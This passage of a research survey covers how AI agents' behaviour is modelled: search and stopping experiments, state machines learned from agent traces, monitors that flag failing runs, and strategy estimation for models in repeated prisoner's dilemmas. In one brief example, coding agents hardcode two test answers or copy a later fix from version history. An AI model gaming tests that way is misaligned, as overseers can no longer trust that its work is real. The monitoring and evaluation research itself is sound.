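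A further test varied the quality of the information players started with. Six cells were open from the beginning. Three were always random, and the other three were, depending on the condition, random, extreme, or the ones that the resource-rational model predicted would be most useful to people. Human earnings rose across these conditions from 163 to 170 to 175 points. GPT-5's rose from 172 to 177 to 180, while GPT-4o Mini's stayed between 130 and 138. GPT-4o Mini gained little from better information even when it was free, so buying too much was not its only problem.

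The 2026 study covered fourteen models. The stronger reasoning models, among them o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people in how often they followed defaults and suggestions. Reasoning effort had a large effect. GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time at minimal effort and less often at higher settings, but low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort in these games, and medium effort about 100 times as much. Net earnings subtract the price of every look but not this expense. Cherep and colleagues also found that models often differed more from people in how they searched than in what they earned. They caution that one can't tell from such a stylised game how large the effects would be elsewhere, though some nudges had large effects in their earlier work in realistic web shops.

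### Stopping, and using what the search has found

Newer studies apply the same approach to agents that search through documents. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) reports two runs, one before and one after training, in which a model had to pick one of 14 options and pay for each inspection. Both versions picked the same option, worth 93.29. The untrained version inspected all 14 at a cost of 134 and finished at −40.71. The trained version stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, and finished at 66.29. It wrote that further scouting would probably not be worth the cost. That reasoning matches the price-conscious rule, but a single pair of runs can't show how regularly the model followed it.

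Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, studied when agents stop searching. They had seven agents answer questions using a search tool that the researchers could break, making it return off-topic paragraphs. After each result, they asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation whether the result was useful. The models whose judgments they recorded called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it was right on 114.

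An agent that stops gathering information late may be responding to the evidence or only to the number of steps taken. The researchers therefore compared histories of equal length. Their measure, Δ, is the probability of answering when every result so far was useless, minus the probability when the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful. Δ is positive if an agent stops because useless results have accumulated, and zero if it responds only to the number of steps. The four open-weight models scored between −0.11 and −0.02 without intervention, and between 0.33 and 0.37 when the harness made them answer after five useless results in a row.

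In this experiment too, different stopping rules produced similar success. Telling Qwen3-8B how many steps it had left raised its success rate to about 46%, and the enforced rule raised it to 47%. Doubling the number of steps showed the difference between the two. Agents under the enforced rule stopped at the same point as before, while the small models that knew their budget answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made about twice as many searches on a broken tool, with no gain in success. Long searches may have been reasonable under the original prompt, which mentioned neither the limit nor the penalty for giving no answer, but stating both did not make these models respond to the evidence. Most of the agents were small, and only Claude Sonnet 5 partly based its decision to stop on the evidence without being prompted to.

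An agent can also search poorly because it misjudges which information is worth having. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, isolate this cause by giving different models the same pool of information and the same selection rule, so only the models' ratings of the information can differ.

An agent that opens a document may not use it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built 1,000 small fictional worlds and logged what ten models searched for, which documents appeared, which ones they opened and what they answered. In one experiment, the first page of results always included one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and the researchers swapped their order. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, Claude Opus 5 never gave that answer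 in the 58 trials in which it opened the right document, but gave it in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of the 181 trials in which it opened the right document.

The comparison does not establish that Opus 5 should read more or that MiniMax should make better use of what it reads, because the models chose when to open a document, and the trials in which they did so may have differed in other ways. The search results also showed nine-word previews that often gave away a document's answer, so a document could have influenced a model that never opened it. When Xiao and Yu told agents to seek out opposing evidence or read both sides, some opened more opposing evidence and became less accurate, while others became more accurate but hardly changed what they opened.

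## Recovering a state machine from many runs

A coding agent has many more actions to choose from than a player in the basket game, who can only open a cell or choose a basket, and its runs rarely repeat. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) studied 2,000 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software. They counted 1,730 different sequences, even after grouping the agent's 175 commands into a few categories. To find what the runs have in common, they turned them into a finite-state machine, a model with a limited set of states and the actions that lead from one to another.

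### Building the machine

The first step is to replace every message in a trace with a symbol for the kind of activity. If the message calls a tool, the tool's name becomes the symbol. Otherwise the program looks for an action tag or a command, and if it finds neither, it records who sent the message and what type of content it holds. Suppose this gives the same sequence for eight runs (an invented example):

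user → search → edit → search → execute

The user asks for a repair, and the agent searches the code, edits a file, searches again and executes the program.

The second step is to build a prefix tree, in which every distinct beginning of a run has its own state. Here the tree has six states, one for the start and one after each of the five activities. It reproduces the recorded runs exactly, but it has no loops, so it can't cover a run in which the agent edits twice.

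In the third step, the program merges all states that follow the same activity. The states after the first and second searches become one, which creates a loop from search to edit and back. Five states remain, one for each of the four activities plus the start. In general, a machine with an alphabet *A* of symbols has |*A*| + 1 states.

The merged machine also allows runs that nobody recorded, such as one with two or ten edits. It could not cover new runs without generalising in this way, but the eight traces give no evidence that the agent would ever edit twice.

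Finally, the program drops any transition that occurred only once in all the runs, unless it is the only way out of a state. If a ninth run went straight from the user's request to the "execute" state, the program would drop that transition. This removes flukes, but it can also remove an action that an agent takes once in thousands of runs, which may be what a safety tester is looking for.

### Fit and surprise

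Replay fitness is *k*/*T*, where *T* is the number of activities in a run and *k* is the number that the machine can follow. For example, a new run goes user, search, edit, execute. The machine has no transition from edit to execute, so it follows three of the four activities, and the fitness is 0.75.

Fitness ignores how common each transition is. Cho and colleagues therefore also estimate the probability that activity *a* comes next in state *q*:

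P̂(*a* | *q*) = (*C*(*q*, *a*) + α) / (*C*(*q*) + α|*A*|).

*C*(*q*, *a*) is the number of times *a* followed *q*, and *C*(*q*) is the number of times anything did. The constant α, which the researchers set to 1, smooths the estimate by giving activities that never followed *q* a small probability instead of zero. The eight runs give these values:

| State | Next activity | Times seen | Smoothed probability | Surprise in bits |
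|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | user | 8 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 0.42 |
| user | search | 8 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 0.42 |
| search | edit | 8 | 9/20 = 0.45 | 1.15 |
| edit | search | 8 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 0.42 |
| search | execute | 8 | 9/20 = 0.45 | 1.15 |

The surprise of a step is −log₂ of its probability, and the cross-entropy of a run is the average surprise per step:

*H* = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log₂ P̂(*a*ₜ | *q*ₜ).

For the original sequence, *H* is 0.71 bits, compared with 2 bits for guessing among four equally likely activities. In the new run, the step from edit to execute has a probability of only 1/12, which raises the average to 1.39 bits.

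### Why observed runs do not reveal the true machine

A record of runs contains only positive examples, which are sequences the agent produced. A negative example would be a sequence the agent could never produce, so even failed runs are positive examples.

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every finite-state machine from positive examples alone, however many examples it sees. Suppose the recorded runs contain anything from one to nine edits. The true limit may be nine, or there may be no limit. If the learner concludes that there is no limit when the limit is nine, no later run will correct the mistake, because every run with up to nine edits fits both rules. If the learner always picks the lowest limit that fits the runs, it will never reach the right answer when there is no limit.

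Two standard algorithms, RPNI and EDSM, normally use negative examples to decide which states they must not merge. Both went wrong on the SWE-agent runs. RPNI merged almost nothing and kept 59,510 states, while EDSM merged everything into one state that allows any sequence.

Cho and colleagues settle for a more modest target. They recover the machine that contains every pair of successive activities in the agent's behaviour, and they calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose each transition appears in a run with probability at least *p*. The chance that *N* independent runs all miss a particular transition is at most (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is no more than e^(−*Np*). With *r* transitions, the chance of missing at least one is therefore at most *r*e^(−*Np*). To keep this below δ, the tester needs

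*N* ≥ (1/*p*) ln(*r*/δ).

The SWE-agent machine has 51 transitions. With *p* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 100 × ln(1,020), or about 693 runs.

The result depends heavily on *p*, which the researchers assumed. Transitions that appear in one run in a thousand would require about 6,930 runs. Real runs are also not fully independent, which raised the number needed by about 11% on average. The proof ensures only that every transition appears at least once, but the procedure's final step can drop a transition that appears exactly once, so a strict guarantee would need somewhat more runs.

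### Twelve datasets and the prediction of failure

Cho and colleagues applied the method to twelve public datasets of 184 to 8,337 runs each, from coding, web browsing, computer and phone use, customer service and other tasks. The machines had between 7 and 43 states and took a fraction of a second to build. Replay fitness on held-out runs was at least 0.997. When the researchers shuffled the activities within real runs, the machines rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled runs on the datasets tested. Deleting a single activity was harder to detect, and 39% of the telecom runs altered this way still fitted.

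Nine datasets had labels suitable for predicting failure. The researchers trained a classifier on features from each run and measured its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Dataset | Task | Runs | States | AUROC on held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 0.941 |
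| WebArena | Web browsing | 8,337 | 25 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | Safe or unsafe behaviour | 1,000 | 15 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | Desktop programs | 5,000 | 25 | 0.890 |
| τ²-bench airline | Customer service | 800 | 18 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 2,000 | 25 | 0.799 |
| τ²-bench retail | Customer service | 1,824 | 19 | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 2,166 | 27 | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | Coding, synthetic | 500 | 10 | 0.703 |

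Replay fitness did not predict whether a run would succeed, since failed runs fit the machine as well as successful ones. The classifier instead used each run's cross-entropy and measures for each state, such as the number of visits, message length and number of errors.

Much of the predictive power comes from these details rather than the order of actions. On SWE-agent, the cross-entropy of the transitions alone scored 0.452, slightly worse than guessing. In a separate comparison using one simple type of classifier, features from the machine scored 0.813, while ordinary statistics of the action sequence, which need no machine, scored 0.793. The machine is mainly useful for finding where problems occur. It can show, for example, that errors accumulate while the agent is editing.

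The researchers also simulated a monitor that stops SWE-agent runs likely to fail. On average, it intervened after 32% of the run. It caught 95.5% of the failures, and 85.9% of the runs it stopped were failures. But 84.3% of all test runs failed, so stopping runs at random would have been nearly as precise. The monitor's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of failures caught, was 0.904, compared with 0.914 for a rule that stops every run.

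Whether looping back to earlier states suggests failure also depends on the task. Failed SWE-agent runs looped about twice as often as successful ones (55 times versus 25). On WebArena, successful runs looped more than failed ones (9.9 times versus 6.4), perhaps because finding the right page takes some exploring.

### Does the harness matter more than the model?

GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all attempted the same tasks in the three τ²-bench datasets. Cho and colleagues built one machine per dataset from all four models' runs, and each machine replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. They take this as evidence that, within these tasks, the harness shapes the structure of behaviour more than the model does.

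The perfect score is weak evidence, because the machine already contained each model's own transitions. Building a machine from one model's runs and testing it on another's is more informative. In that test, the average fitness was 0.962 for airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, so the models' transitions largely overlap. But all four models worked under the same conditions, and a researcher would have to vary both the harness and the model to find out which matters more.

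The machine also records only which activity may follow which. Two models can share every transition and use them with very different frequencies. Even equal frequencies can conceal a difference. Suppose model P produces the eight runs from the earlier example, each with exactly one edit. Model Q also makes eight runs. In four of them it searches once and executes without editing, and in the other four it edits twice:

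user → search → edit → search → edit → search → execute

Every transition occurs eight times for P and eight times for Q. The procedure therefore builds the same machine with the same probabilities for both, although P always edits once and Q never does.

Real traces contain such longer patterns. On SWE-agent, the machine predicted the next activity with a cross-entropy of 1.07 bits, and a predictor that also used the last seven activities reduced this to 0.69. The models also differed in how they failed. A failure predictor had an average AUROC of 0.877 when trained and tested on the same model, but 0.786 when tested on another model.

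Other studies have held the harness fixed and looked for differences between models. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. They measured six features of each agent's behaviour, including the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring and the number of test runs. All 60 pairs differed on at least two features, and 58 differed on at least three. When they split a single agent's runs into two halves, the halves differed on three or more features in only 0.8% of cases. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) likewise reports that models with the same solve rate can take different paths through successive versions of the code.

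The differences can be large enough to identify a model. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models six short coding tasks with complications such as a test that failed temporarily or contradicted the instructions. When the harness was known, the method identified the right model 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness, compared with 4% for guessing. The method also used the wording of the agents' plans and reports, so the result does not show that actions alone would have been enough. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) used patterns of actions to identify which of ten agents produced each run, with 85.7% accuracy, but those agents differed in harness as well as model.

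The harness also affects how an agent behaves. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with the harness's own editing tool in a generic harness and 92% in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 made under 1% of its edits this way in the generic harness and 31% in Codex. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three harnesses, each with the same two models, on 50 tasks and found that each harness had a characteristic pattern of failures that appeared with both models.

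Few studies make it possible to compare the effects of the model and the harness. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) criticises earlier work for comparing agents that differed in both, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one harness and DeepSeek-V3 in another. Oderinwale makes a rough comparison using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two agents use actions in the same proportions and 1 when they have no actions in common. The divergence was 0.533 for one model in two harnesses and 0.518 between generations of the same model family. The effects look similar in size, but the first figure comes from a single model, and one of its two harnesses followed a nearly fixed script.

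The evidence supports a narrower claim than Cho and colleagues make. A harness and its tasks largely determine which moves are available and which can follow each other, while models differ in how often they make each move and in the longer patterns their moves form.

### ATLAS and other ways of merging

Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, use a rule for merging that can preserve longer patterns. Their system runs an older algorithm called Alergia, which merges two states only if similar things happen after them. Suppose the agent passed through the two states *n*₁ and *n*₂ times, and a certain activity came next in shares *f*₁ and *f*₂ of those cases. Alergia keeps the states apart if

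|*f*₁ − *f*₂| > √(½ ln(2/ε)) × (1/√*n*₁ + 1/√*n*₂).

The right-hand side is a threshold that allows for chance differences, and a smaller ε raises it. In model P's runs, edit always follows the first search and never follows the second, so the shares differ by 1. With eight runs and ε = 0.005, the value Cho and colleagues used when they tested Alergia, the threshold is 1.22, so the algorithm merges the two searches. With twenty runs the threshold falls to 0.77, so Alergia keeps them apart and the machine shows that P edits exactly once.

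ATLAS also differs in how it chooses symbols. A language model reads all the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and the environment's responses. It merges categories that mean the same thing, then assigns each step one action category and one response category. The Alergia algorithm turns the resulting sequences into a Markov chain, a state machine with a probability on every transition.

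The researchers tried this on an agent that tests computer security, running it 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable practice systems. In the example they describe in detail, the agent usually started by gathering information and sometimes got sidetracked by malformed commands. Once it had found a weakness, it exploited it immediately in 30% of cases. In the rest, it kept exploring even though it already had the information it needed. The researchers say they do not know exactly why.

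Such machines can be too large to read, so the researchers simplify them. For one system, they reduced 57 states to 7 by keeping only the shortest routes to success. For another, they merged groups of states connected by loops, which cut 41 states to 7 but hid an important step inside one of the groups. They have not yet tested whether the diagrams help people understand an agent. Twenty runs can also miss rare transitions. A transition that appears in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of being missing from all twenty.

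A hidden Markov model can also separate two searches that serve different purposes. In this model, the agent moves between unseen states, each of which produces visible activities with certain probabilities. An algorithm estimates the states and probabilities that best explain the traces. The states have no names, so the researcher has to work out what each one means, if anything.

Another set of methods comes from process mining, which companies use to reconstruct how orders or insurance claims move through their offices. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their machine is essentially a directly-follows graph, one of the field's standard tools. More elaborate process-mining methods often produce models that allow almost any order of activities. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) uses process mining to map an agent's workflow, then groups the texts the agent produced at a chosen point on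 the map to find how successful and failed runs differ there.

Cho and colleagues compared several of these methods on the SWE-agent runs.

| Method | Size of the model | Replay fitness | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging by last activity | 25 states | 0.999 | Misses longer patterns |
| Alergia | 35 states | 0.999 | Fewer observations per state |
| Hidden Markov model | 25 states, set in advance | 1.000 | States have no names |
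| Inductive Miner (process mining) | 44 places, 70 transitions | 0.999 | Allows many orders that never occurred |
| RPNI | 59,510 states | 0.646 | Hardly generalises |
| EDSM | 1 state | 1.000 | Allows everything |

Features from Alergia's larger machines predicted failure less well than features from the simpler machines in cross-validation on eight of nine datasets, probably because each state in the larger machines had fewer observations. A tester may therefore prefer the simpler machines for warning of failures, but may still prefer Alergia's for describing a strategy.

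### How the choice of symbols limits what a machine can show

The rules of a repeated game define the symbols for an agent's moves, which makes it easier to match those moves to known strategies. In a coding task, someone has to choose the symbols, and no algorithm can recover a distinction that they leave out. Among the agents that repaired the leap-year function, the one that hardcoded two answers and the one that fixed the general rule produce the same sequence if every change to a file counts as "edit". If looking at the version history counts as "read", the agent that copied the later fix looks like any agent that read the code first.

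Symbols can also be too fine-grained. SWE-agent's successful runs used only 9 of the machine's 25 states, while the failed runs used all 25. The 16 extra states came from rare variants in how the program had parsed tool output, and these variants had more chances to appear in failed runs because there were about five times as many failed runs as successful ones. The difference therefore doesn't show that failing agents behave more chaotically.

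Replay fitness does not help in choosing an alphabet. Cho and colleagues tried one that recorded little more than who had sent each message, and fitness stayed at 0.999 or higher. A single symbol for everything would score a perfect 1. Failure prediction was more sensitive to the choice, and on the customer-service tasks the coarse alphabet lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.20. Symbols can also reveal the outcome being predicted. In a dataset of phone use, the last activity was either "complete" or "incomplete", so the classifier predicted failure perfectly, and the researchers left this result out of their main comparison.

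Oderinwale builds longer symbols from the data by repeatedly joining activities that often occur next to each other, so a frequent sequence such as search, edit, search can become one symbol. With that symbol, even a machine that merges by last activity would distinguish model P from model Q. But someone still has to define the basic activities the method starts from.

#### Checking the coder

A coder is the person or program that assigns the symbols. The usual check is to have two coders label the same steps independently and measure how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead when one symbol is very common. If two coders each label 90% of steps "read" and 10% "edit" at random, they will agree on 82% of steps by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

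κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. In this example, an observed agreement of 82.4% gives a kappa of only 0.02.

Badertdinov and Golubev report the same figure, 82.4%, for their own rule-based coder. It should be much more informative in their case, because they used ten categories and chose the sample to cover different kinds of action. They compared the program with six language models on 500 steps and counted a label as correct if at least five of the six chose it. Agreement was lower on what kind of file an action concerned (77.0%) and on whether a change created, edited or deleted something (68.8%), so they treat measures that depend on these labels with more caution. The comparison excluded the 6% of steps on which the models disagreed about the main category, which are probably the hardest. It also involved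 no human coders, and the six models may share mistakes.

Language models agree with each other much less when the question is more abstract. When Oderinwale had models from different families classify whole traces, their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa below 0.05. Testers should therefore measure agreement on the specific symbols they use, and not assume that a model that recognises a file edit can also recognise a strategy.

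The coder should also not know how the run ended. In ATLAS, the language model sees the whole run when it labels each step. It might label an early discovery "exploitable" because the agent later exploited it, and the state machine would then show a link between discovery and success that came partly from the labelling. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar method for conversations, in which a language model reads all the sessions, lists the activities and then labels each turn.

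A tester can reduce these risks by defining the symbols on one set of runs and then applying them to a second set with the outcomes and model names hidden. Two coders should each label enough examples of every symbol that matters, including rare ones such as opening the version history. The tester can then build one machine from each coder's labels. A loop that appears in only one machine may reflect that coder's habits rather than the agent's.

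## Matching an agent's moves to a list of known strategies

Economists and biologists have spent decades identifying strategies players might follow in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game with only two possible moves. A tester can start with these strategies and check which one best explains an agent's moves.

In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used these payoffs, in points:

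| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 30 | 0 |
| You defect | 37 | 17 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns more than cooperating, yet two defectors earn 17 each while two cooperators earn 30 each. In a single round, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate. If the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did earlier, and cooperating can earn more overall. In this experiment, every round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so players could not plan around a known last round.

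Five strategies appear on most lists.

| Strategy | First move | Later moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | Copies the other player's previous move |
| Grim trigger | C | Cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | Cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, otherwise defects |

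Win-stay-lose-shift gets its name from the payoffs. It repeats its move after earning 30 or 37 and changes it after earning 17 or 0.

### How well a strategy explains a history

Agents rarely follow a rule perfectly, so the usual model includes an execution accuracy, β. In each round the agent makes the move its strategy prescribes with probability β, and the other move with probability 1 − β. If *m* of the agent's *n* moves agree with strategy *k*, the likelihood of the history is

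P(history | *k*) = β^*m* (1 − β)^(*n* − *m*).

Suppose that β is 0.9 and an opponent defects once in six rounds (an invented example).

| | Moves in rounds 1 to 6 | Agreements | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C C D C C C | | | |
| Agent | C C C D C C | | | |
| Tit-for-tat | C C C D C C | 6 | 0.5314 | 0.89 |
| Always cooperate | C C C C C C | 5 | 0.0590 | 0.10 |
| Grim trigger | C C C D D D | 4 | 0.0066 | 0.01 |

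The last column divides each likelihood by the sum of all three, which assumes that the strategies were equally probable beforehand. Only round 4 separates tit-for-tat from always cooperate, and it favours tit-for-tat by β/(1 − β), or 9 to 1. If the agent were less accurate, with a β of 0.6, the same move would favour tit-for-tat by only 1.5 to 1.

The result also depends on which strategies the tester included. Win-stay-lose-shift would have defected in round 5, after the agent had defected against a cooperator, but it matches the agent's other five moves. Adding it to the list lowers the probability of tit-for-tat from 0.89 to 0.81.

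Suppose the opponent never defects. Tit-for-tat, always cooperate and grim trigger then prescribe cooperation in every round, so they match the agent's moves equally often, whatever the agent does. Each gets a probability of one third, and more rounds against the same opponent would not change that.

### Estimating the mix of strategies in a group

Economists usually want to know how common each strategy is among many players. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, introduced what researchers now call the Strategy Frequency Estimation Method (SFEM). It treats the group as a mixture in which a share πₖ plays strategy *k*. Nobody knows which strategy player *i* follows, so the player's likelihood is an average over all the strategies, weighted by their shares. The method looks for the shares and the accuracy that maximise

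Σᵢ ln [ Σₖ πₖ β^*m*ᵢₖ (1 − β)^(*n*ᵢ − *m*ᵢₖ) ],

where *n*ᵢ is the number of moves player *i* made, *m*ᵢₖ is the number that agree with strategy *k*, and the shares add up to 1. (This is the version that Anwar and Georgalos use. Dal Bó and Fréchette measured the noise on a different scale.)

The estimated shares can then replace the equal starting probabilities in the six-round example. If 70% of the group always cooperate, 20% play tit-for-tat and 10% play grim trigger, the probability that this agent plays tit-for-tat falls from 0.89 to 0.72, because a single retaliation is weaker evidence when few players retaliate.

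Dal Bó and Fréchette applied the method to 266 students, using the five strategies above and a sixth that punishes a defection for two rounds. They varied the reward for cooperation and the chance of another round. An estimated 92% of players always defected when both were lowest, but none did when both were highest, and 56% played tit-for-tat instead. Always defecting and tit-for-tat together accounted for 80% of the data.

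The estimates assume that each player keeps the same strategy from one game to the next, so the researchers used only games that began after 110 rounds of experience, when behaviour had probably settled. They also acknowledged that finite data cannot, in principle, identify a strategy because infinitely many are possible, a problem that the short list works around.

### GPT-5.2 against 180 people

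Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play seven repeated games each, for a total of 30 rounds. 180 of the participants played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and knew it was an AI, and the other 54 played against each other. Some of those who faced the AI could not chat with it, some could chat before each game, and the rest before every round. The researchers then ran SFEM on GPT-5.2's moves.

| Estimate for GPT-5.2 | No chat | Chat before each game | Chat before every round |
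|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 90% | 47% | 64% |
| Grim trigger | 8% | 43% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Two-round punishment | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Execution accuracy β | 0.970 | 0.976 | 0.966 |
| Rounds that followed a defection | 46.5% | 15.8% | 16.1% |

Tit-for-tat describes GPT-5.2 best in all three conditions, and GPT-5.2 never looked like a player that always defects. Many more copies of the model matched grim trigger when there was chat before the game. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the changing shares to the different histories of play GPT-5.2 encountered rather than to a change in its strategy. In every condition, it began about nine games in ten or more with cooperation.

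Anwar and Georgalos also warn that near-universal cooperation makes strategies hard to tell apart. Until somebody defects, every strategy on their list except always defect prescribes cooperation. In the conditions with chat, fewer than one round in six came after a defection, so the estimates depend on a small part of the data. They therefore treat these estimates as descriptions of play consistent with a set of strategies. The 90% estimate for games without chat is based on much more evidence.

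The warning also applies to their results about people. When players could chat before every round, the most common strategy against another person was tit-for-tat (40%). Against the AI, the most common was "always cooperate" (40%), and tit-for-tat disappeared. People may be more forgiving towards the AI, but it almost never defects first, so a player who would have retaliated may never have had a reason to, and would then look the same as one who would never retaliate.

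All the AI players were copies of one model, so a share of 64% may describe a single policy that sometimes retaliates against a defection and sometimes doesn't, rather than 64 in 100 players following a rule.

The chat gives some independent evidence. GPT-5.2 announced a reciprocal or trigger rule in 98% of its relevant statements, and the estimated share of tit-for-tat and grim trigger together reaches 90% with before-game chat. But the model could read the chat when it chose its moves, so the announcement may have influenced its play. People's messages were less useful for this comparison. SFEM classed 40% of those who played against another person as tit-for-tat players, but none of their messages stated such a rule.

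After a person defected in a game without chat, GPT-5.2 defected for 2.4 rounds on average, longer than people did in return. This could reflect an unforgiving strategy or tit-for-tat, which also keeps defecting for as long as its partner does. To distinguish them, a tester has to check whether GPT-5.2 kept defecting after the person had returned to cooperating.

### Training a classifier on artificial players

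A second approach trains a program to recognise strategies from examples. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) applied it to games played in FAIRGAME, a framework for running games between language models (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025, *FAIRGAME*). A researcher sets the payoffs, number of rounds, language and each agent's personality, and the software turns these settings into prompts. In the standard games, two copies of a model play ten rounds, and the prompt describes each copy as either cooperative or selfish.

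Huynh and colleagues first simulated games in which players followed one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift. In some games, 5% of the players' moves were random errors. The researchers then trained several kinds of classifier to identify the strategy. The best, an LSTM (a neural network designed for sequences), was right about 94% of the time on the games with errors.

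The researchers applied the LSTM to the language models' games, where it assigned the four strategies probabilities that summed to 1. They analysed a game only if, for each of the two agents, one strategy had a probability above 0.9. They set the other games aside for separate study because these might contain behaviour unlike any of the four strategies.

Their published shares therefore describe only the play that resembled a listed strategy. For example, win-stay-lose-shift makes up 46.5% of the labels for Llama 3.1 405B, but the model did not necessarily use it in 46.5% of all its games. The researchers also counted every strategy that fitted a sequence of moves, so one game of unbroken cooperation could count towards three strategies.

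SFEM instead keeps every game and treats moves that fit no listed strategy as errors, which lowers the estimate of β. A low β can be a sign that the list fits badly, and a tester who discards the uncertain games loses that sign.

#### Which option is cooperation?

Huynh and colleagues call option A defection and option B cooperation, but their description of the payoffs implies the opposite. They print this table and describe its numbers as payoffs, with 10 as the best result and 0 as the worst.

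| First player's choice | Second player chooses A | Second player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| B | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

Buscemi and colleagues, who introduced the same table, define its numbers as penalties. A player who chooses A therefore loses 6 instead of 10 against A, and nothing instead of 2 against B. But two players who both choose A lose 6 each, while two who both choose B lose only 2 each. This makes A defection. If the numbers were rewards, B would be defection, because it would earn 10 instead of 6 against A, and 2 instead of 0 against B. Huynh and colleagues correctly label A as defection, and their results also count penalties, but their ordering of the payoffs is wrong. A reader who trusted that ordering would mistake every agent that always cooperates for one that always defects.

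The paper has other inconsistencies that are harder to resolve. Its conclusion describes Llama as often defaulting to always defect, although Llama's most common label was win-stay-lose-shift. The main text ranks Arabic and Vietnamese prompts as the most likely to produce constant defection, but the appendix ranks English first and links Vietnamese with constant cooperation. These findings about language are too inconsistent to use.

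### What happens when the payoffs get larger

Much of the same group then ran a larger experiment, reported in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). The paper confirms that the numbers are penalties and that B is cooperation. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by the same factor, λ, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. Standard game theory predicts that this has no effect, just as converting prices from pounds to pence does not change which shop is cheapest. This prediction assumes that the agent cares only about the penalties and is not affected by how the numbers are written.

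Five models played 10,000 games in five languages, and all five changed how often they cooperated.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest | Exactly one strategy fits, λ up to 0.1 | Exactly one strategy fits, λ from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 17.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 32.2% | 15.6% |
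| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | 72.1% | 53.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 44.6% | 17.1% |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were large. A tester who used only one scale could have called it a defector or a cooperator, depending on the scale. The personality instructions were also unreliable. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative, but Qwen and Grok cooperated more when called selfish at every scale. Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including how models process small decimals, but their experiment cannot distinguish between them.

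It also cannot isolate the effect of language, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the numbers as penalties but then tell the agent to maximise its reward. The researchers kept this error so that their prompts would match the original ones.

Han and colleagues are more careful with strategy labels than the earlier paper. They first check whether an agent's ten moves match exactly one of the four strategies, several, or none. They use a trained classifier only when these checks don't identify a single strategy, and they describe its labels as resemblances. Most games matched several strategies or none. No strategy on the list matched 94.6% of the games labelled tit-for-tat or 97.1% of those labelled win-stay-lose-shift.

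A low figure in the last two columns of the table can mean either that no listed strategy fits the agent well or that several fit equally well. At the largest scale, Claude departed from even its best-fitting strategy in about two rounds out of ten, so the list describes it poorly. Grok departed from its best-fitting strategy in only 0.37 rounds, but it cooperated almost constantly, which several strategies explain equally well.

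### When the right strategy is not on the list

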